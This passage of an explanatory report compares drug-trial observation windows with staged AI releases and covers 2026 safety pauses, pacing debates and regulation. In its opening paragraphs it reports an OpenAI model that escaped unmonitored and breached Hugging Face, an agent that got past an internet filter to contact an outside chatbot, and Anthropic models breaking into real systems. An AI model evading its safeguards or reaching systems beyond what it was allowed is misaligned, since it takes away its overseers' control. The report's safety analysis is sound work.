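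OpenAI used the time to strengthen its monitoring. The Next Web's *OpenAI is rewriting its safety rules after the Hugging Face breach* reports that the company admitted nobody had been monitoring the model that escaped. OpenAI required its most capable training runs to use a new monitoring system, which adds about 20% to the computing they need. OpenAI's *Path to Astra* (2026) reports that the largest run restarted on 28 August. On 1 September the company confirmed that Astra had reached the Critical level, and two days later it began the release, with the strongest hacking abilities restricted. The Critical threshold therefore contributed to a delay and to limits on access, but OpenAI still released the model within weeks.

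A second pause followed in September. On 20 September an OpenAI agent got past an internet filter during training and contacted an outside chatbot, according to the Press Trust of India's *OpenAI pauses training of top AI models after agent bypasses internet curbs*. OpenAI stopped that run, then paused all other training, testing and tool use for its most capable models. The Associated Press instead linked the pause to agents that had probed US government websites over the summer. OpenAI said it would resume training once it was confident it had additional safeguards, which left the decision to its own judgement.

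The same month, OpenAI dropped its plan to release Astra's successor because the new model had done worse in safety tests, according to a Wall Street Journal report cited in Exame's *Cientista-chefe da OpenAI propõe limite até IA ser mais segura* (2026). This is the clearest case in 2026 of a company cancelling a model's release because of bad test results.

Anthropic halted its cybersecurity evaluations in July after noticing signs that its models had broken into real systems. *Improving our alignment and security efforts* (Anthropic, August 2026) reports that the company also paused some higher-risk training for several weeks.

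Anthropic later postponed the first stage of training its next model from November to January, a delay of at least six weeks, so that it could improve the model's alignment and protect its weights from theft. Mathur, in *Anthropic pushes next AI model to January*, reports that Amodei said no incident had prompted this delay, and that Anthropic also moved more than 100 additional employees to safety work. Anthropic separately paused the general release of new advanced models, according to Eadicicco (2026), in *Anthropic is pausing the release of advanced AI models to improve safety*. Tech Trenches describes this pause as a hold on some newer models until the software that detects misuse improves.

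Tech Trenches points out that outsiders cannot easily check the training delay, because nobody outside Anthropic saw the original schedule, but it accepts that the schedule probably did change. Anthropic had mentioned a delay of more than a month in its October filing for a stock market listing, where a false statement would carry legal risk.

It is also unclear how much anyone learned about late harm during these pauses. When a trial suspends accrual, the number of pending outcomes falls. But Anthropic delayed only training and released two models in the same month, so it added to the number of recently released models while it worked on the security of the next one.

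Anthropic has now set one waiting period in advance. After training a model that advances the frontier, it will wait 14 days before using that model for research aimed at making later models more capable. Safety and security research is exempt, and Anthropic decides which projects qualify. Amodei calls the rule an experiment and wants Congress to require every leading developer to wait 60 to 90 days.

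The rule is meant to stop AI systems from speeding up their own development too much, so it does not delay public release. Its window would also be short for detecting slow harms. If a harm were spread evenly over six months of use, 14 days would cover about 8% of it, and 60 to 90 days would cover between a third and a half.

### The dispute over pace

In *We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2*, Amodei (2026) argues that the probability of an AI disaster depends on how carefully developers train and test their models, and on whether they will hold one back when something looks wrong. He believes AI progress has become too fast for this work to keep up. His first essay, in September 2026, proposed that outside evaluators work inside the companies with access similar to employees', that democratic governments and the industry govern the pace together, and that the United States seek cooperation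 with China on safety.

The second essay, published in November, outlines a law that would require companies to assess risks before they trained a new frontier model or used one internally, and would let regulators block training as well as release. Amodei still opposes a complete pause. He thinks authoritarian states might build powerful AI first, that a pause would delay large benefits in medicine and other fields, and that developers can build AI safely.

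OpenAI's chief scientist, Jakub Pachocki, prefers a limit on capability to a fixed wait. In *OpenAI scientist proposes industry AI limits tied to model intelligence metric* (2026), he proposes that developers agree on a common limit and not cross it until they can understand and monitor AI behaviour well enough to meet a specific milestone. OpenAI's chief executive, Sam Altman, supports the idea, but it is still a proposal.

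This resembles a trial that raises the dose only after certain results are complete, but it is hard to find a measure of the dose. Pachocki suggests perplexity, which measures how well a model predicts the next piece of text (lower is better). On a fixed sample of OpenAI's own code, the logarithm of perplexity was about 0.99 for GPT-3.5 and 0.91 for GPT-4. He thinks new capabilities might appear at around 0.68 to 0.70, but he doesn't know which ones.

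Exame points out that companies' perplexity figures are not directly comparable because the companies use different data. It adds that later training can make a model more capable without changing the perplexity measured at the first stage. A scaffold would not change that perplexity either. Two systems could therefore be equally far below the limit even if one could do much more, which is why Pachocki wants to combine perplexity with other measurements.

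Other industry leaders and the US government are less willing to slow down. According to ETV Bharat's *Zuckerberg Says Meta Delayed Muse AI Launch Over Safety Concerns*, Mark Zuckerberg of Meta suggested in September that an industry-wide slowdown was unnecessary. He said Meta had delayed one of its own models over safety and security concerns, which is an argument for letting each company decide for itself. President Trump said that the United States was "not going to be putting on brakes", as the Associated Press reported in *Trump vows to never 'stifle' AI as leading executives urge caution*. His administration's accord with six technology companies, signed the same month, is voluntary.

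Anthropic's policy contains a stronger argument against a company slowing down alone. If careful developers stop while others continue, those with the weakest protections set the pace, and the careful ones lose influence and the chance to do safety research. But this is mainly a reason to get everyone to slow down together, which critics such as Noah Giansiracusa, a mathematician at Bentley University, think is impossible. He told Scientific American earlier in the year that there was "zero chance" of a slowdown and that he did not believe Anthropic's call for one was genuine.

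International competition limits how far a US law could go. Amodei estimates that American companies are rarely more than 6 to 12 months ahead of Chinese ones. If a 90-day wait delayed everything a company did, two such waits would use up a six-month lead. In practice the company would lose less time, because its researchers could keep working with older models during the wait, but that would also weaken the slowdown.

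Any agreement would also need someone to check that companies kept to it. Anthropic has begun working with embedded evaluators, who could in principle confirm when training stopped and what staff did in the meantime. Mowshowitz, in *On Dario's Second Pacing the Frontier Essay* (2026), welcomes them but argues that developers have not given them the full access promised, partly to protect trade secrets.

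## How far does the comparison between drug trials and AI releases hold?

People compare AI releases with drug trials for different reasons. In May 2026, the White House economic adviser Kevin Hassett said the government was studying an order under which companies would release models "after they've been proven safe, just like an FDA drug", according to Bloomberg Government's *White House Prepares Order to Boost AI Security, Hassett Says* (2026). *The White House Wants to Vet AI Models* (Hatheway, 2026) cites clinical trials as a case where society does not leave companies to judge their own risks. The AI Now Institute's *Lessons from the FDA Model* values the information that drug regulation makes companies produce. In *Comparing AI Labs and Pharmaceutical Companies* (2024), mxschons, a physician who has worked in clinical trials, stresses that drug companies claim safety only within a certain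 scope.

None of these versions deals with patients who are still under observation. We can judge whether an observation window makes sense for AI by checking whether AI releases meet the assumptions of TITE-CRM. The answers in the table are inferences from the method, not published findings.

| What TITE-CRM needs | Do AI releases meet it? | What follows if they do not |
|---|---|---|
| A treatment that stays the same | Partly: the weights of one version stay fixed, but the software around them changes | Earlier follow-up counts for less after each change |
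| Separate patients | Partly: users differ, but every copy has the same weights | A million users may provide little more evidence than one |
| A known window | Rarely | Nobody can say what share of the follow-up is complete |
| A usable guess about timing | Rarely | Any weight for partial follow-up is arbitrary |
| Harms that can be counted | Some of them | The estimate leaves out the rest |
| A dose that can be stopped | Yes on the developer's own servers, no for downloaded weights | A bad result can change only later releases |

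### Where the assumptions fail

A drug keeps the same molecule throughout its clinical trials, although developers can change the doses, the patients and the trial's structure. *Drugs currently in clinical trials will likely not be impacted by AI* puts the average length of this stage at 10.5 years. A chatbot, by contrast, might have a 12-week window and a developer who changes its tools or standing instructions every four weeks. If each change is large enough to restart follow-up, no version gets a weight above one third. If the changes are minor, some of the earlier follow-up still applies, but it is hard to say how much.

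*Advancing Trustworthy AI in Healthcare Through Meta-Research* (2026), a workshop report, also contrasts stable drugs with changing AI systems. It still treats the comparison as a useful rough guide, because researchers can measure what a treatment does without fully understanding how it works.

US policy now includes a fixed period for the government to review advanced models before release. This allows more time for testing, but it isn't an observation window in this sense because it provides no follow-up of ordinary users. An early draft of the order that followed Hassett's remarks allowed up to 90 days for the review, and the final order cut this to 30 days, according to Michigan Public's *Trump signs AI safety order seeking voluntary review of new models* (2026). The review is voluntary, and Axios' *Trump dodges AI rules for now with latest executive order* (2026) reports that the order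 does not compel companies to share information about their latest models.

Cancer investigators can often guess the timing of toxicity from earlier patients, as they did in the olaparib lung cancer trial. AI developers have few such records, and some AI harms don't follow release by a predictable interval, because they begin when somebody publishes a better scaffold or when people start using a model for something new. In the pooled cancer trials, the risk of a first severe toxicity fell after the first cycle, but a model's risk could rise over time as the tools around it improve.

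Developers can count dangerous answers or break-ins more easily than cases of emotional dependence. *The Watchtower Imperative* (2026), a proposal for monitoring AI in the way regulators monitor drugs after approval, gives the example of a sudden rise in the length of chatbot sessions. Longer sessions may be healthy engagement in adults but a sign of dependence in adolescents, so an average over all users would hide the problem. The proposal also ranks incidents by severity instead of acting on their number. A trial does some of this ranking in advance when it defines which toxicities count as dose-limiting.

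A hosted model can be easier to manage than a drug only when it has to be stopped. OpenAI restored the earlier version of GPT-4o in about a day, whereas fialuridine went on damaging patients' livers after they stopped taking it. It is unclear what corresponds to a drug's dose, because an AI developer can admit more users, add tools, allow larger budgets or release a new model. TITE-CRM's single curve works only if a higher dose is at least as toxic as a lower one. A new model may be safer than the old one in some ways and more dangerous in others, so the old one's record doesn't fit on the same curve.

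### A million copies of one model

TITE-CRM multiplies together one factor for each patient, which treats the patients as independent evidence about the same risk. Suppose each patient has a probability p of a harm within the window, and n patients each have weight w. The chance that none has had the harm so far is (1 − wp)ⁿ. If p is 20% and w is one half, this chance is 35% for ten patients and about 0.003% for a hundred, so a clean record from a hundred patients halfway through the window would be strong evidence that the risk is below 20%.

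Now suppose that the harm comes from a fault in a model's weights, which every copy has or none has, and that it appears at the same point in everyone's use. There is a 20% chance that the fault exists. If it does, there is a 50% chance that it would have appeared by now. The chance of a clean record so far is 1 − wp, or 90%, whether the model has one user or a million. The chance that the fault exists and has yet to appear is

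p(1 − w) / (1 − wp) = 0.1 / 0.9 ≈ 11%.

This formula is for a single pending patient. A developer who treated a million users as a million patients would conclude that the danger was almost gone, when it had only fallen from 20% to 11%.

A shared fault also makes the number of people harmed harder to predict. If a million patients each had an independent 20% risk, the total harmed would be very close to 200,000. If a million AI users instead faced a 20% chance of one shared fault, the average would be the same, but there would be an 80% chance that nobody was harmed and a 20% chance that everybody was. Adding users would increase the number harmed if the fault were present, without making the proportion harmed more predictable.

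Most real cases fall between these two. Patients can share a vulnerability too. In the TGN1412 trial, researchers learned little more about the danger from six men than they would have from one. Users of the same AI model ask it different things, so wide use can still reveal a great deal.

Suppose again that there is a 20% chance of a fault, but that this one would cause one query in 100,000 to fail. After 10,000 queries without a failure, the chance that the fault exists is still about 18%. After a million, it is about 0.001%, if the queries are varied and somebody would notice a failure. Wide use is therefore a good test for faults that depend on rare inputs, but a poor one for faults that depend on conditions no user has yet reached, such as a year of daily conversation.

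People also use a widely adopted model in settings its developer did not plan for. *Toward an Evaluation Science for Generative AI Systems* (2025) compares this with doctors prescribing a drug for an unapproved purpose, which is very hard to anticipate before release. Monitoring can improve later tests. In one of the paper's examples, an FDA database of medical device incidents revealed failures that depended on patients' race, and health officials used the findings in new guidance on whom device trials should include.

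### Testing the model and testing the system

If a model's behaviour depends on its setting, tests of the model alone may not show how it will behave in use. Vishwarupe, Flechais and colleagues (2026), in *Deployment-Relevant Alignment Cannot Be Inferred from Model-Level Evaluation Alone*, state this as a formula:

B = f(M, S, C).

How an AI system behaves in use can depend on the model's weights, the scaffold and the context, including the users, their tasks and any human supervision. Testing the model alone cannot determine that behaviour unless the scaffold and context are fixed or make no difference.

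In one example, two clinics use the same model to answer questions about drug interactions. In one clinic, the software passes on the model's first reply. In the other, the software makes the model ask about the patient's history, medicines and allergies before it recommends anything. The clinics would get different advice from identical weights, and testing the weights alone could not reveal the difference.

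Vishwarupe and colleagues also ran a small experiment with 180 transcripts, using three models and four scaffolds. One scaffold was a plain chatbot, and another told the model to help users check its answers. Without knowing which scaffold was used, two coders scored each transcript from 0 to 2 for this kind of help. The checking scaffold raised Claude Opus 4.7's average from 0.42 to 2.00, but GPT-4o scored 0.33 with every scaffold. A developer could not have predicted the effect on one model from the effect on the other.

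With only 15 transcripts per combination, the experiment is too small to measure modest effects. It also tests whether a model follows an instruction to be helpful in a particular way, which is weak evidence about dangerous behaviour. But the differences Starace found between scaffolds on research questions support the same conclusion, and the argument behind the formula does not depend on the experiment.

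The formula also applies to drugs, since a drug's effect depends on the patient, the dose and any other medicines. Trial investigators therefore fix the treatment in a protocol and limit their conclusions to similar patients. Vishwarupe and colleagues similarly recommend testing AI with fixed scaffolds, reporting the exact set-up and stating which uses the evidence covers. Their argument is therefore a stronger reason to copy trials more closely than to drop the comparison.

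They also answer the objection that companies already measure live use through A/B tests and usage data. Those methods measure whether a system meets the company's goals, which may differ from what is good for the user. For example, the sycophantic GPT-4o update did well in its A/B test.

However, whole systems need many more tests than models alone. In NPR's *This is how evaluators test if an AI model is safe* (2026), the Stanford researcher Anka Reuel says that going from a model to a system, and then to several interacting agents, adds many more sources of variation. Suppose a developer wanted to test one model with ten scaffolds in ten settings. Ruling out a failure rate of one in 1,000 would take 3,000 tests without a failure for each combination, or 300,000 in total. The developer would then have to repeat many of them for the next model.

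### The case against drug-style approval

Carpenter and Ezell (2024), in *An FDA for AI?*, examine a more demanding version of the comparison, in which a regulator requires tests and can block a product until satisfied with the results. They argue that this approach works for drugs because drugs meet conditions that the most advanced AI may not.

Regulators first need to know what they are approving, which for a drug is the molecule. With AI, fine-tuning or a new scaffold can change the risk, and it is unclear when an approved model has become a new product. This also makes incident reports hard to combine, because two reports that name the same model may concern quite different systems. *Approval Regulation for Frontier Artificial Intelligence* (Carpenter, 2024), an earlier draft, describes a resulting dilemma in which a broad definition would give regulators so many models to inspect that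 they would miss dangerous ones, and a narrow definition would let dangerous ones escape inspection.

Regulators also need to know which harms to look for. Drug regulators have long experience of liver damage, for example, and can estimate its probability. For AI, Carpenter and Ezell doubt that anyone can assign probabilities to all the known harms, or even list every harm that matters. Testers tend to examine dangers that someone has already imagined. The stress tests that banks went through before the 2008 financial crisis did not include a severe enough fall in house prices.

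Carpenter's draft uses a standard insurance model to explain why this matters. Total harm by time t is the sum of the costs of all incidents so far:

X(t) = Y₁ + Y₂ + … + Y_N(t),

where N(t) is the number of incidents and each Y is the cost of one. A forecast needs the distribution of costs as well as the number of incidents. Suppose, as an illustration, that nearly every incident costs $1,000 but one in 10,000 costs $1 billion. After 1,000 incidents, there is a 90% chance that no billion-dollar one has occurred. The average cost so far would then be $1,000, about a hundredth of the true figure. Counting more of the ordinary incidents would improve the estimate of how often they happen without revealing what the worst one could cost.

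The third difficulty is that AI risks can spread. A failed drug usually goes unused, whereas thieves could copy and use an unreleased model, so regulators might need to approve some activities before training begins. Strict rules in one country would also give limited protection if companies could develop models elsewhere. Carpenter and Ezell therefore think international agreement matters much more for AI than for drugs.

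Finally, many organisations may share responsibility for one system. The company that deploys a model often did not train it and may lack the information or staff to test it. If cheaper methods let small groups build or modify powerful models, regulators may not know who they are. Enforcement is imperfect even for drugs. Carpenter and Ezell cite a study of drugs that the FDA approved in 2008, which found that five years later companies had fulfilled only 26 of 85 commitments to conduct further studies.

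Carpenter and Ezell regard enforcement and the lack of well-defined risks as the greatest obstacles to approval, but they do not claim that it could never work. US drug regulation developed slowly. A 1906 law let the government inspect drugs and remove them from the market, but the government did not review drugs before sale until the 1930s or require proof that they worked until 1962. AI regulators could likewise begin with registration and incident reports, and use them to learn which harms to measure. They could also support better tests, and detect large training runs through the companies that supply the computing power. Carpenter and Ezell acknowledge that a catastrophe could happen before regulators had learned enough.

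Much of this case concerns a government's power to refuse approval. A developer that stages its own release does not need that power, and it knows which model it is running, so the argument about enforcement is weaker against voluntary observation windows. But the changing product and the unknown harms are as much a problem for a developer as for a regulator.

### Deliberate misuse

Drug trials measure harm to the people who take the drug. In *Comparing AI Labs and Pharmaceutical Companies*, mxschons points out that trials are not designed to test whether someone could use a drug to attack others, and that drugs have little history of harming bystanders. For AI, such misuse is one of the main concerns.

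mxschons suggests measuring it with large experiments in which many teams try to misuse a model. If 3,000 teams with $1 million each all failed, the developer could be 95% confident that fewer than one such team in 1,000 would succeed. The experiment would cost about $3 billion. mxschons estimates that roughly 1,000 groups in the world have resources of this size, though not all of them would try. If they all did, and each had a one in 1,000 chance, there would still be a 63% chance that at least one succeeded.

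This calculation also assumes that attempts are independent. One patient's DLT does not make the next patient more likely to have one, but an attacker who gets past a model's safeguards can publish the method for others to copy. The first users in a staged release are also unlikely to include many attackers if the developer chose people it trusts. A quiet first month would then be weak evidence about misuse after a wider release.

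Staged release may also be unnecessary if the developer runs tests that draw out the model's dangerous abilities, leaves a safety margin for what the tests miss, builds safeguards that resist attack, and monitors use closely. A slow rollout then adds little protection, especially if the model is only slightly more capable than those already available.

This argument holds only if all of these protections work, and their record is mixed. Some of Anthropic's early tests left out basic methods of drawing out a model's abilities, and nobody at OpenAI was monitoring the model that broke into Hugging Face. A developer that cannot be sure of its protections can benefit from first offering a model to fewer people, without fine-tuning or powerful scaffolds.

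### Counting use instead of days

Asimov Press' *AI Won't Automatically Accelerate Clinical Trials* explains that human bodies need time to process a drug and develop side effects. Some AI failures depend on the amount of use rather than elapsed time. The three million clean queries needed to rule out a one-in-a-million failure rate take 300 days at 10,000 queries a day, but three days at a million a day. For such failures, it would make more sense to set the observation window at three million queries than at a fixed number of days.

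Total use is the wrong measure for a harm that builds up in one person. If a million people each chat with a model for five minutes, their chats add up to about nine and a half years, but none of them has used it long enough to become dependent on it. A developer would therefore need a different measure for each type of harm. The table shows one possible scheme, extrapolated from the cases already described.

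| Type of harm | What to count before widening access |
|---|---|
| Rare dangerous answers | Varied queries |
| Failures late in long tasks | Runs that have reached a set length |
| Emotional dependence | People who have used the model regularly for a set number of months |
| Failures under heavy traffic | Users active at the same time |

Cancer investigators already use different observation windows for different toxicities, as in the sitravatinib trial. No major AI developer appears to have published a similar rule for widening access to a model. The closest attempt is Jones and colleagues' method, which forecasts rare failures from the expected number of queries, but they tested it as research, not as a condition for release.

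Developers would also need reliable records of use. *Open Problems in Frontier AI Risk Management* (2026) lists the main sources for monitoring after release: data on where companies have built a model into their products, data on how people use those products, and reports of harm. A developer can count queries on its own servers, but it cannot track what people do with weights they have downloaded.

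With new scaffolds, the developer would instead have to test again after each important change, because no amount of past use shows what a future tool will add. *Clinical Harness for Governable Medical AI Skill Ecosystems* (2026) proposes this for medical AI. A tool would first run silently, without affecting care, and then go through a trial in which clinicians kept control. It could move to the next stage only after meeting criteria set in advance. After release, a new version or repeated overrides by clinicians could trigger fresh validation or suspension. This resembles a trial protocol more than most AI companies' policies do, but it is only a proposal.

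Penda Health tried part of this in Nairobi, where its tool ran in the background for half of the clinicians. OpenAI's framework requires new tests after some of the company's own changes. Even among AI health tools registered with the FDA, only 9% had a plan for monitoring after release, according to a review cited by Dolin, Li and colleagues (2025) in *Statistically Valid Post-Deployment Monitoring Should Be Standard for AI-Based Digital Health*. They recommend one statistical test for changes in the data a tool receives and another for a decline in its performance. The first could show a hospital that its patients no longer resemble those in the original tests before anyone has confirmed more errors.

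Of these remedies, only a safety margin allows for improvements that have not yet been invented. Anthropic has tried one but could not be confident that its tests measured the margin. A margin also covers only the abilities that a developer has thought to test.
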